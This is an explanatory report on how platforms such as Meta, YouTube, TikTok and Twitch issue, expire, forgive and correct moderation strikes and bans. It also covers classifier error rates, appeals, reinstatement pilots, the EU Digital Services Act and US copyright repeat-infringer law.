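# Strike expiry, amnesties and appeals in automated platform enforcement

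## How a detected violation becomes a ban, and where forgiveness can enter

Social media companies write rules about what people may post, search for posts that break those rules, and penalise the accounts behind them. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fourteen platforms and more than two hundred papers, treats guidelines, detection and enforcement as connected parts of one process. Penalties range from a warning label on a single post to loss of the account. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram alone, so software does most of the searching and a growing share of the penalising.

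A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties on an account. Platforms add up strikes within a rolling window, such as the last 90 days. As the total grows, the account moves up a penalty ladder from a first warning to a permanent ban, also called disablement or termination. YouTube, for instance, terminates a channel that gets three strikes in 90 days, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

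A platform can end a penalty early through forgiveness or correction. Forgiveness eases or ends a penalty for something the platform still regards as a violation, while correction reverses a penalty it should not have imposed. Either may leave the user with a clean record, but someone forgiven for a threat and someone wrongly penalized for a joke have very different claims to it. Most published figures combine forgiveness and correction.

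### From a joke to a disabled account

In 2023 Meta rewrote Facebook's penalty system. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, by Meta's vice president of content policy, Monika Bickert, gave an example of what had been going wrong. Someone jokingly posts "I'm on my way to kidnap you," meaning that they are taking out to dinner a friend who has had a rough day. The post could violate Meta's policy on violence and incitement without the writer realizing it.

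As Meta describes its technology, one AI model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech or graphic violence, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it, or sends it to a human reviewer. The action usually depends on a threshold. Suppose the model puts the chance that the kidnap post is a threat at 0.93, and Meta deletes everything above 0.9 (both numbers are only for illustration). The system deletes the post without anyone reading it. At 0.7, the post might have gone to a reviewer, who could have spotted the joke. If Meta lowers the threshold, it catches more real threats but also deletes more jokes.

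Removal does not always bring a strike. Under the rules in Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), the company gives no strike for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for severe violations in posts more than four years old. It may count several removals as one strike if it made them together without notifying the user each time. Some offences bring no strike, such as sharing one's own financial information, which Meta removes to prevent fraud. The exemption closest to the joker's case covers violations about which Meta has extra context, but automatic removals tend to lack that context.

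Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024) describes the penalties for strikes on Facebook for most violations. The first strike results in a warning. From the second to the sixth, Meta limits particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and every later strike for 30 days. If the violations continue after that, Meta disables the account, but the document doesn't specify how many strikes this takes.

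Before 2023 Meta resorted quickly to 30-day blocks, which Bickert conceded had frustrated well-intentioned people and done little to teach them the rules. One stated reason for holding back until the seventh strike was that Meta does not always get its decisions right. Milder penalties for early strikes therefore protect both people whom Meta wrongly penalised and people who broke a rule once, without anyone having to tell them apart.

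Users may struggle to work out which penalty they face next. Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025) sets the threshold for 30-day restrictions, or even removal of the account, at five strikes, while the other page sets it at ten. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a June 2026 ruling by the Oversight Board, the panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, points out the contradiction. Meta also counts strikes on Instagram, but it told the Board that it never temporarily suspends accounts there for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature open to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. An ordinary Instagram user can therefore go from a run of warnings straight to a ban.

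### Why a small error rate produces many wrongful strikes

The kidnap joke could be a false positive, an innocent post that a system treats as a violation. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, so the remaining removals are false positives. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. Moving the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report precision and recall, along with accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. Accuracy is close to useless here because nearly all posts break no rules, so a system can score well by leaving them alone. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15%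 recall for its moderation of users' content. Self-reported precision ranged from 86% for the same YouTube system to 99.8% for X.

Meta also publishes a worldwide estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta prefers to add that fewer than one in a thousand of all the posts on its platforms came down in error, which is also true, but only people whose posts Meta removes can get strikes, so the one in ten is the number that bears on them. (Facebook's precision in the EU reports was higher, at 96%. That figure covers automated systems, while the worldwide estimate takes in human reviewers' decisions too, which may explain some of the gap.)

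TikTok's EU figures allow a short calculation. The company removed about 112 million items there between July and December 2025, and 93.8% of its enforcement happened without human review, as the trade publication Social Media Today reported. TikTok put the precision of those automated decisions at 97.6%, which leaves 2.4% wrong:

112,000,000 × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months.

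That is nearly 14,000 a day. The number is rough, because it depends on TikTok's own measure of what counts as correct and some of those removals will not have brought a strike. The mistakes also fall more heavily on people who post often. Someone who posts twenty videos a week gives the classifier twenty chances to be wrong, so a prolific account that has broken no rules can pick up several strikes within one rolling window, while an occasional poster picks up none.

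Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people relabel samples of removed posts against its own policies. If the relabellers read the kidnap joke as literally as the classifier did, its removal counts as correct. Errors also come in bursts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. One account could receive several strikes from such a burst within days.

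### Bans that skip the ladder

A single-violation ban is a permanent ban for one grave act, imposed outside the strike system. Meta's standard example is posting child sexual exploitation material, but credible threats of violence, trade in high-risk drugs and human exploitation can also lead to one. YouTube likewise terminates a channel for one case of severe abuse, such as predatory behaviour.

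The Oversight Board describes the strike system and what it calls the "one and done" approach as two tracks that run mostly in parallel. Both applied to the account in its June 2026 case. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had restricted the account ten times in the preceding year, seven of them for 30 days, and the account was close to the threshold for an automatic ban but had not reached it. Meta banned the user for the threats, with the strikes as supporting evidence, and the Board agreed.

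The Board was less satisfied with the design. Meta's *Account Integrity* policy promises penalties in proportion to the severity of the violation, the account's history and the risk to others. But the Board found that for grave violations, Meta had no option between a permanent ban and relying on the usual strike system. It suggested that a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be fairer.

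A false positive does far more damage on this track because no lesser penalties come first, so the user has no strike that could expire and no warning to clear by taking a course. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content when they had posted nothing of the kind. The comments can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write in and nobody has checked their accounts individually. But they are consistent with Meta's statement that it may disable accounts based on indirect signals, such as liking or saving violating content or belonging to a group that it has removed.

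### Where forgiveness and correction enter

Five mechanisms can ease or undo a penalty, and they act at different points.

| Mechanism | Where it acts | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Remission through training: the user completes a short course on the rule | Just after a warning or strike | Forgiveness |
| Strike expiry: the strike stops counting after a fixed time | On the ladder, before a ban | Forgiveness |
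| Appeal: the user asks the platform or an outside body to review a decision | After a removal, strike or ban | Mainly correction |
| Amnesty: the platform lifts penalties for a whole class of users at once | After a strike or ban | Mainly forgiveness |
| Reinstatement: the platform lets one banned user return | After a ban | Forgiveness, unless the ban was a mistake |

The joker's case shows why the last column matters. Under Meta's rules, the joker's strike expires after a year, as does the strike of somebody who posted the same words and meant them, and nobody finds out which of them was joking. A successful appeal does much more for the joker, because Meta restores the post and removes both the strike and the restriction as soon as it accepts that it made a mistake. Expiry leaves the post down and lets the strike count for the full year. Training clears the record quickly, but the user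 has to sit through a lesson on a rule they may not have broken.

Bickert's example leaves open whether the user broke the rule. She wrote that the sentence could violate the policy, and offered it as a case in which Meta decides wrongly or misses the context. If the rule covers only real threats, the removal was an error and Meta owes the user a correction. If it covers the words whatever the writer meant, the user did break it, and Meta can only offer forgiveness. In many disputes over strikes, the reviewer's reading of the rule similarly determines whether the user can ask for a correction or only for forgiveness.

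Lifting a ban is sometimes neither forgiveness nor correction in the strict sense. Late in 2025, Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts so that it was not enforcing policies that no longer exist. Those bans may have been right when Meta imposed them, but the company no longer regards the conduct as a violation. An appeal can also end in forgiveness, as when a reviewer confirms a grave violation but reduces the ban to a suspension because of mitigating facts. The Board would like Meta to be able to do this.

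### How much of the process software now runs

Platforms automated detection first. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), the company's technology found more than 90% of violating content in most categories before anyone reported it. Even when a user reports a post, a person may never review it, because Meta's technology handles the report automatically if it can analyse the post.

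TikTok took down about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, Social Media Today reported. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported that automation accounted for 152.6 million (87%) of the 175.3 million videos TikTok removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and that the company reinstated 8.4 million after further review.

Platforms across the industry must log their moderation decisions, with reasons, in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026 it showed 3.8 billion decisions over six months, 43% of them fully automated. These figures combine online shops and social networks, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a Facebook post. Their accuracy also depends on the companies' own reporting. Trujillo and colleagues found that X had marked nearly all its decisions as manual although it made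 them almost instantly, and that Facebook and Instagram had logged no fully automated decisions while reporting extensive automation elsewhere.

Once a removal has produced a strike, a program only has to add it to the account's total and compare the total with a threshold to decide the penalty. Meta disables accounts at scale this way, with one threshold for standard strikes and another for severe ones.

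People still take part in review, but their role is shrinking. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems and rely less on the outside firms that supply human moderators. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If that holds for other kinds of content, wrongful strikes should fall, but results from one category that Meta chose to publicize are weak evidence that it will. In the same announcement, Meta launched an AI support assistant worldwide that tells users why Meta removed their content, what appeal options they have and what happens next.

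Moderator staffing has also fallen. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 update. Meta's EU figure fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900 by August, according to the newsletter writer Paul Drecksler (2026).

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) leaves the final decision on appeals against account disablement to people, at the stage where a wrongful ban does the most harm. But many people who wrote to the Oversight Board described appeals that failed within moments of submission, apparently with no human involved. The Board called these experiences anecdotal but took the worry seriously. It held that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the same decision through the same automated process and expects a different result.

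## Strike expiry rules as platforms write them

Meta keeps a strike on an account for a year, while YouTube and TikTok drop it after 90 days. Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, drops minor violations after 90 days and more serious ones after one or two years. It is hard to judge how strict these periods are without knowing how many strikes lead to a ban, and of the four, only YouTube publishes that number.

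| | YouTube | Meta | TikTok | Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts | The day YouTube issues the strike | When Meta applies the strike (by implication) | Not spelled out | Not spelled out, but users can look up each expiry date |
| How long a strike counts | 90 days | One year | 90 days | 90 days if minor, one to two years if graver |
| Ban threshold | Three strikes within 90 days | Unpublished; standard and severe strikes have separate thresholds | Unpublished; varies by policy and feature | Unpublished; repeat suspensions lengthen and can become indefinite |
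| What never expires | A warning, unless the user takes a course; bans for severe abuse | Bans for one grave violation | Bans for one grave violation | The most severe violations |
| What training can clear | A warning, never a strike | The warning for a first violation | Nothing in the published terms | In a pilot, a suspension |

YouTube has the most precise expiry rules. Each strike expires 90 days after the company issues it, regardless of any other strikes. The one-week freeze on uploads that comes with a first strike, however, begins only when the user acknowledges the strike. Deleting the offending video does not remove the strike, and YouTube may issue a strike for a video the user has already deleted.

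On its page about counting strikes, Meta says only that strikes expire after one year. The year must run from the strike, not the post, because Meta can still give a strike for a severe violation in a post that is nearly four years old, and that strike would otherwise have already expired. One post can also produce more than one strike, because a post to a Page or group that the user manages may count against that Page or group too.

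A short expiry window with a low strike threshold can allow about as much rule-breaking as a long window with a high threshold, if the violations are spread out. A YouTube channel that gets a strike every 46 days never has more than two in force, so it can get eight in a year without reaching the three that end a channel. On Facebook, eight strikes in a year lead to a three-day block on posting. YouTube is stricter when violations are close together, since three strikes in one week can end a channel, while the third strike on Facebook only limits particular features.

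Mistaken strikes can cluster, as they did when a bug briefly doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025. A 90-day expiry doesn't help a channel that gets three strikes from a faulty classifier in one week. Meta keeps a wrongful strike four times as long, but its Facebook penalty ladder gives users more room to appeal before the penalties become severe. How much room is uncertain, because Meta's own pages are inconsistent about whether 30-day blocks begin at five strikes or ten. Instagram users get less warning than channels or Facebook users, because they lose only live video before a ban.

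TikTok's terms are the hardest to establish. Its Community Guidelines were due for replacement on 24 September 2026, according to toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the text. The company's explanations of its strike system are older, ranging from a 2023 announcement to the help page *Content violations and bans* as it stood in March 2025. Under those terms, TikTok counts strikes separately for each policy area, such as safety and civility, and for each feature, such as comments or direct messages. It permanently bans an account that reaches the threshold in any one of them.

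### Warnings, and the courses that clear them

YouTube introduced its warning in February 2019. Before that, penalties varied with where the violation happened and how many earlier violations there had been. A first strike on a video, for example, could freeze live streaming for 90 days. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* gave every channel one warning, with no penalty beyond the removal of the content, and made the penalties after that uniform.

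Oddly, YouTube's strikes expired after 90 days but its warning never did. A creator who got the warning in 2019 and broke the rules again in 2022 received a strike and could not upload for a week, even though a strike from 2019 would have expired years earlier.

In 2023 YouTube began to let users clear the warning by taking a policy training, a short lesson in the app on the rule they had broken. By April 2024 its help page stated that a warning would expire 90 days after the user took the training. The current page adds that the 90 days start when the user completes the training, not when YouTube issued the warning, so users have a reason to take it promptly.

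If a user breaks the same rule again within the 90 days, the warning may stay and the channel may get a strike. If they break a different rule after the training, they get another warning. YouTube excludes some warnings from the scheme and may stop repeat offenders from taking courses. On its main help page, a repeat violation "may" bring a strike and three strikes "may" end the channel, but both are "will" in its *Community guidelines tips*. A creator who has broken the same rule twice can't tell from these pages whether YouTube has any discretion.

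Good conduct alone does not clear the warning. A creator who ignores the training course still has the warning after five years without breaking a rule, while one who takes the course has a clean record in three months. Software can check whether someone has completed a course more easily than whether they have reformed.

In 2024, TikTok added a warning strike similar to YouTube's from 2019. TikTok (2024) announced that a user's first violation brings a warning that does not count towards a ban, and every later violation brings a strike that does. Users get only one warning unless they successfully appeal against it, which makes them eligible for another, according to the company's answers in Aimuengheuwa (2024), *FAQs about TikTok Community Guidelines*. TikTok's terms do not include a course that users who did break the rule could take to become eligible again.

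Meta introduced a similar option for Facebook creators in August 2024 and later expanded it. When users break a rule for the first time, they can complete a short course in the app to have the warning removed from their record. They can use the course again if they go a year without another violation. Severe violations, such as sexual exploitation or selling high-risk drugs, do not qualify.

Twitch has tried something more generous. In a pilot for Partners, the streamers with whom it has its closest commercial ties, a suspended user reads an article about the rule and takes a quiz. The terms are in Twitch's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the programme:

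- The streamer has one attempt and must score at least 80% before the suspension runs out.
- Anyone who passes becomes eligible for a shorter suspension, and a suspension that Twitch shortens no longer counts on the record.
- If the streamer breaks the same policy again during the pilot, Twitch puts the old suspension back on the record and doesn't offer the quiz a second time.

The pilot began with hateful conduct, which Twitch otherwise keeps on record for one to two years, and a *Harassment Education Article* has the same pass mark for harassment. A Twitch quiz can therefore clear a serious violation, whereas a YouTube course can clear only a first warning. A relapse cancels the forgiveness. Twitch also separates forgiveness from correction more clearly than the other platforms do. A streamer who fails the quiz must serve the full suspension unless Twitch decides it imposed the penalty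 wrongly. Later sections cover how many people use such courses and whether they behave better afterwards.

### The reasons companies give for letting a record lapse

Until 2025, violations on Twitch never expired. Twitch announced a new system in which they would on 19 February 2025, according to Richman (2025), in *Are Kick ban rules changing how bans work on Twitch?*. PC Gamer's *Twitch is changing its suspension policy* quotes the company's explanation that counting every violation permanently, however minor, "disproportionately impacted longtime streamers", who could be suspended indefinitely for small infractions spread over years. Twitch added that the old system had made no allowance for people who had learned from their mistakes.

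The two reasons support different rules. If the point is that people learn, then expiry should depend on some sign of learning, such as a clean period or a course. The point about longtime streamers is that more time on air gives them more chances to break a rule. Suppose that a streamer who is on air for thirty hours a week commits one minor infraction a year, and that five infractions bring an indefinite suspension (Twitch publishes no such number). With a permanent record, the streamer is suspended after five years despite behaving no worse in the fifth than in the first. A 90-day record prevents that even if the streamer has learned nothing. It also limits the damage from wrongful strikes that users never appealed.

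Twitch now sorts violations by severity. It treats cheating in an online game as a minor violation, which expires after 90 days. Insider Gaming reported that a first cheating offence brings a one-day suspension. Hateful conduct stays on the record for one to two years. Amazon Ads' *Twitch's approach to brand safety, monetization, and brand suitability controls*, a guide for advertisers, compares this to points on a driving licence, where worse offences add more points and stay on the record longer.

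The comparison is imperfect because points on a licence add up whatever the offences were, while Twitch lengthens a suspension when the new violation falls in the same category as one still on record. A streamer who commits "stream sniping" (watching an opponent's broadcast to gain an advantage in a game) and does it again a month later gets a longer suspension. Engadget's *Twitch community guideline violations will now disappear from accounts* notes that the penalty rises even if the second offence was no worse than the first. Under these terms, a month-old sniping violation does not lengthen a suspension for harassment.

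TikTok gave a similar rationale when it rebuilt its system in 2023. In *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system*, Julie de Bailliencourt (2023), the company's head of product policy, wrote that the old mix of temporary restrictions had confused creators and fallen too heavily on people who rarely and unknowingly broke a rule, while doing less to deter repeat violators. TikTok's analysis found that almost 90% of repeat violators consistently used the same feature to break rules, and that over 75% kept breaking the same category of policy. These patterns support counting strikes by policy and by feature, since someone with one strike for a comment and one for a video looks less like a determined offender than someone with two for harassment. As a backstop, TikTok also bans accounts that accumulate a high total across all categories.

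The new system was stricter as well as more forgiving. TikTok described it as a way to remove repeat offenders faster, and announced the 90-day expiry together with permanent bans for accounts that reach a threshold. Twitch also paired expiry with steeper penalties for repeat violations. The companies seem willing to let strikes expire soon if they can act quickly on accounts that keep offending before then.

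Twitch softened its penalties in February 2026 but kept the same expiry periods. Previously, any temporary suspension locked the user out of the whole service. Net Influencer's *Twitch Introduces Separate Streaming And Chatting Suspensions Under New Enforcement Framework* reports that a user who breaks a rule in chat can now still stream but can't chat on other people's channels, while a user who breaks one while streaming can't stream but can still watch and chat elsewhere. More serious violations bring both penalties. Suspensions still last from 24 hours to 30 days.

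PC Gamer's *Discord is moving away from permanent bans* reported that Discord, a chat service with many teenage users, had decided to phase out permanent bans for many violations in favour of one-year bans. Discord's violations also expire, and the company removes them early only if its reviewers find that it issued them in error. Discord (2024) contrasts this approach with the "three strikes" model, using the hypothetical case of a 14-year-old who falls in with a bad crowd, bullies people and gets a year's suspension. By the time the ban ends, the user is 15 and in many ways a different person. This argument for expiry depends on the passage of time, and it is strongest for young users.

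Xbox, Microsoft's games service, announced a strike system in August 2023 and published nearly all the details that other platforms withhold. Strikes last six months. A player gets one for profanity and three for hate speech, and each added strike lengthens the suspension, from one day up to a year at eight strikes. Even then, the player loses access only to social features, such as messaging and multiplayer.

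### Violations that never reach the ladder

None of these expiry periods helps a user whose first offence is one the platform treats as grave, and platforms differ on which offences are grave. Meta treated the joke about kidnapping a friend for dinner as an ordinary violation that would bring a strike, which for a first offence on Facebook means a warning. TikTok's *Accounts and Features* (2024) lists "promoting, inciting, or threatening violence" as a severe violation, alongside trafficking, real-world torture and the sexual abuse of children, and one severe violation is enough for a ban. Twitch has a zero-tolerance policy on violence and threats and indefinitely suspends every account associated with them. If a reviewer on TikTok or Twitch took the joke literally, the user who posted it would lose the account.

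Under Twitch's *Community Guidelines*, a user who says anywhere on the service that they are under 13, even as a joke, permanently loses their account. One of the examples is a chat message that reads "haHAA I'm 12 by the way". Twitch cites the law on children's data as its reason, and its moderators have no easy way to tell a joker from an actual child. Still, a joke in chat is a minor offence for a penalty that never expires.

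When a news organisation, politician or government account reaches TikTok's strike limit, the company keeps it out of users' main feeds for 90 days instead of banning it, though a single severe violation still brings a ban. By contrast, during civil unrest Meta may impose longer restrictions than its standard penalties allow on public figures who incite or praise violence.

Platforms also limit how far back they will look. Meta's exemption for most posts more than 90 days old protects people whose old posts break a new rule or are flagged by a new classifier. Twitch punishes some serious conduct outside its service, such as sexual assault or membership of a hate group, but does not act on off-site content created before 5 March 2018. It may also decline to act if the conduct happened long ago and the person has gone through a trusted form of rehabilitation, such as a prison sentence, but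 it makes no such exception for the worst offences, however old they are.

### The same three violations on each platform

Suppose a creator posts gaming videos on every platform and insults a rival player in three of the videos, on 1 January, 11 April and 31 May 2026. Her record was clean before then, and every company spots each insult the day it is posted and treats it as an ordinary violation of the same policy. For Twitch, suppose also that the insults fall in the 90-day tier and that its penalties follow the pattern for cheating.

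| Platform | 1 January | 11 April | 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, no training | Warning | First strike: one-week freeze | Second strike: two-week freeze |
| YouTube, training on 3 January | Warning | New warning | First strike: one-week freeze |
| Facebook | First strike: warning | Second strike: some features limited | Third strike: some features limited |
| Instagram | First strike: warning | Second strike: at most, no live video | Third strike: at most, no live video |
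| TikTok | Warning, not counted | First strike | Second strike |
| Twitch | One-day suspension | One-day suspension, as the first has expired | Longer suspension |

The differences show up if she does it a fourth time, on 20 June. On YouTube without the training, her April strike is still in force until 10 July, so June's is the third within 90 days and she can lose the channel. With the training, which she finished in January, June's is only the second strike and costs her two weeks of posting. A short course five months earlier decides whether she still has a channel. (This assumes that YouTube gives a fresh warning once the old one has expired, which is the natural reading of its rule.)

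If she had waited until 11 July, the April strike would have expired, and she would have been back to two strikes even without the training. On Facebook, no strike expires before 1 January 2027, and the May strike stays until 31 May 2027. But the fourth strike there brings only another limit on particular features.

On TikTok she will have three counted strikes under one policy on 20 June. The published rules don't state whether that is enough for a ban, though the company says it notifies users who are on the verge of one. In 2024 TikTok was asked about the threshold for a lesser penalty, hiding a whole account from recommendations, and replied that it withholds such numbers so that people can't take advantage of them. YouTube publishes its threshold, so a calculating offender can space violations to avoid ever having three strikes in force, though they would still face several freezes a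 year.

If the January removal was a mistake and she wins an appeal, TikTok restores her one warning. The April violation then uses it up, leaving her with a single strike at the end of May. If she doesn't appeal, she never gets the warning back. On Twitch, an appeal makes almost no difference by April because the January violation expired on the first of that month. When violations expire quickly, winning a slow appeal may not help her, except with the penalty she has already served.

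### What the law adds

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson could recognise as illegal without any real analysis. Platforms must warn the user first, and the suspension must last for "a reasonable period of time". The smallest companies are exempt.

Article 23 requires a platform to examine each case individually before suspending anyone and to consider four things: how many illegal items the user posted within a given time, what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious the misuse was, and what the user intended, if the platform can tell. A strike counter captures the number, and a separate threshold for severe strikes captures some of the seriousness. None of the four companies' published ladders accounts for the share. Three illegal posts are 0.15%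 of an account's output if it has posted 2,000 times and 30% if it has posted ten times, yet both accounts are on the same rung. A counter also cannot record intention, which was the difference between the joker and the kidnapper.

Article 23 applies to illegal content, so it does not cover strikes for lawful posts that break a platform's own rules, such as nudity or mild insults. The platform's terms govern those strikes, and the Act requires only that the platform apply its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.

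Article 23 also does not clearly forbid permanent bans. A permanent ban is hard to describe as a suspension for a reasonable period, so a platform that imposes one goes beyond what the article requires. But the Act's preamble leaves platforms free to take stricter measures against manifestly illegal content linked to serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material, and to act on breaches of their own terms. Permanent bans for repeatedly posting less serious illegal content are harder to justify, because the user could reasonably argue that lawmakers had a suspension in mind.

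Article 23 also requires platforms to set out their policy on misuse clearly and in detail, with examples of the facts they consider and of what determines the length of a suspension. It does not require them to publish the number of strikes that brings a ban, so TikTok's reticence may well be lawful.

American copyright law gives companies a reason to terminate accounts. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, shields online services from damages for their users' infringements. To qualify for this "safe harbour", a service must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell its users about it and reasonably implement it. Congress did not define a repeat infringer, set a number of strikes or specify a period over which to count them.

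YouTube runs a separate set of strikes for copyright. A first violation brings a strike without warning, which YouTube explains in its *Strikes FAQ* as necessary "to comply with the law". That explanation is loose, since the statute requires quick removal after a valid notice and a policy on repeat infringers but does not mention strikes or rule out warnings. Still, a company must record first infringements to identify repeat infringers. Copyright strikes expire after 90 days, and for a first strike the user must also complete a course called Copyright School.

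A user who does not want to wait for a copyright strike to expire has two other options. If YouTube removed the video by mistake, or the use may have been fair, the user can file a counter notification to request a correction. The user can also ask the copyright owner to retract the claim. The owner can agree even if the claim was valid, and YouTube then removes the strike. The Community Guidelines have no equivalent to a retraction, so a person whom a post insulted or threatened cannot lift the strike.

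*BMG v. Cox* concerned how far a company may go in clearing strikes from its records. Cox, a large American internet provider, had a thirteen-step process for customers whom copyright owners accused of illegal downloading. For a time, its staff reconnected customers soon after terminating them and restarted their strike count. A manager explained in an email that this would let Cox collect a few more weeks of payments. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and had lost the safe harbour. It also held that someone can be a repeat infringer without a court having found them liable. The court faulted how Cox reset its records but did not condemn a fixed expiry period that a company applies to everyone.

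Sony and other music companies also sued Cox over its customers' infringement, and in 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the damages in 2024 but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the liability ruling. It held that a provider is liable for contributing only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, meaning that it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough.

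The repeat-infringer rule remains in the statute, but providers like Cox have less reason to follow it, because they no longer need the safe harbour to defeat a claim of this kind. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, objected that the decision undoes the incentive Congress had created. Companies that store and display users' files, as YouTube does, can face other copyright claims, so they have more reason than Cox to keep terminating repeat infringers' accounts.

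## Amnesties and second chances for banned users

Strikes expire on their own, but a permanent ban lasts until the platform decides to lift it. Since 2022 several large platforms have lifted bans, sometimes for one person and once for almost all banned users. People tend to call all of these returns second chances, but the platform may be forgiving the person, undoing a penalty under a rule it has since retired, or yielding to political or legal pressure regardless of what it thinks of the user or the rule. One return can involve all three, and a company that yields to pressure has an incentive to call it forgiveness.

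| Case | Who could return | Who decided | What came back | What the user lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | Suspended accounts, except for lawbreaking or egregious spam | Elon Musk, after a poll of users | The old account | The time away |
| Meta, early 2023 | Donald Trump | Meta, after assessing the risk to public safety | The old Facebook and Instagram accounts | Two years' access, and ordinary treatment until July 2024 |
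| Twitch, standing rule | Indefinitely suspended users, after six months | Twitch | The old account | At least six months on the service |
| YouTube, pilot from October 2025 | Some terminated creators, after one year | YouTube's reviewers | Permission to open a new channel | The old channel, its subscribers and its advertising income |
| YouTube, test from October 2026 | Some channels facing termination for spam | YouTube, or the creator by deleting every video | The same channel, with its subscribers | The offending videos or the whole library |

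### Applying to return to YouTube or Twitch

Until October 2025, YouTube terminated channels for life. A user who had lost one channel could not open or use another, a rule YouTube restated in April 2023, and the company would reclaim any unpaid revenue from a channel opened in violation of it. Users could return only by winning an appeal, and YouTube says it upholds most of the terminations that creators appeal.

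Under YouTube's pilot, creators can request a new channel a year after their termination. YouTube excludes people it terminated for copyright infringement and people who broke its Creator Responsibility policies, which cover serious misconduct on or off the platform. It also excludes anyone who has deleted the old channel or Google account, since applicants have to log in with it. Reviewers consider whether the violations were particularly severe or persistent, and whether the creator's conduct has harmed or may continue to harm the YouTube community. They look at every channel the applicant has owned, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Explains Why Only Some Banned Creators Will Be Welcomed Back*.

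Android Authority's *YouTube will start letting the worst creators back on the platform* (2025) is sarcastic about the copyright exclusion, but the exclusion has a legal basis in the repeat-infringer rule. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* explains that someone terminated over a mistaken copyright claim can still file a counter notification.

An approved applicant starts a new channel and does not get the old subscribers back. The creator may upload old videos again if they meet the current rules, and may apply to the Partner Program, through which YouTube shares advertising revenue, once the new channel meets the program's criteria. Joseph Mercola's case gives a rough idea of how many subscribers a returning creator can lose, though he started posting again in 2024, before the pilot existed. He had over 300,000 subscribers when YouTube terminated his medical channel in 2021 over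 claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and about 27,800 on his active channel in late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube's free speech turnaround*.

YouTube gives creators no further chance for now if it terminates them again, according to a company announcement quoted by PPC Land. MediaPost reported that rejected applicants cannot come back either. YouTube's own account of the pilot includes neither limit.

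A successful appeal is worth far more than a new channel, because it restores the old one. YouTube also judges appeals by the rules in force at the time of the appeal, so a creator can win because the rule they broke no longer exists. But creators can appeal only within one year of termination, and can request a new channel only after that year. Suppose YouTube terminated a creator in early 2021 for claiming that fraud had decided the 2020 American election. YouTube dropped its rule against such claims in 2023. If the one-year limit applied, the creator's time to appeal had already run out, and they can request only a new channel, on the same terms as somebody who broke a rule that still exists.

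The person who joked about kidnapping a friend would be in a similar position. In the first year, they might establish on appeal that it was a joke. After that, they can only ask to start again with no subscribers, and the platform doesn't have to decide whether the threat was real.

In August 2026 YouTube still described the scheme as a gradual pilot and warned that people who met the criteria might not yet see the option to apply. It does not appear to have published how many people have applied or how many it has approved. What little is known comes from individual creators, mainly conservative commentators whose cases the Washington Examiner followed:

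- Lauren Chen lost her channels in September 2024, after American prosecutors alleged that two employees of Russian state media had funnelled $10 million to her company. They charged neither her nor the company. YouTube told her she was ineligible for the pilot and did not explain why.
- Tim Gionet, a streamer known as Baked Alaska, got a new channel but not his old one, which had around 100,000 subscribers. By his account, YouTube told him this was because the original ban was for hate speech.
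- The streamer Sneako got his old channel back after a three-year ban.

Gionet complained that YouTube had fully restored Sneako and others for the same violation as his, but the Examiner attributed Sneako's ban to the old COVID-19 rules. If the newspaper is right, treating the two differently makes some sense, since YouTube has retired those rules and still prohibits hate speech. But Sneako's ban was three years old, well outside the appeal period, so YouTube must have gone beyond its published terms to restore his channel.

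In September 2025, after news of the pilot was out but before YouTube had opened it, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes started new channels. YouTube took both down within hours (Marcus, 2025, *Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes taken off YouTube hours after rejoining*). Gizmodo quoted a company statement explaining that terminated users still could not open new channels.

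Twitch lets users apply for reinstatement six months after an indefinite suspension, half as long as YouTube's wait. A successful application reopens the old account, so streamers avoid the biggest drawback of YouTube's pilot, which is having to start again from nothing.

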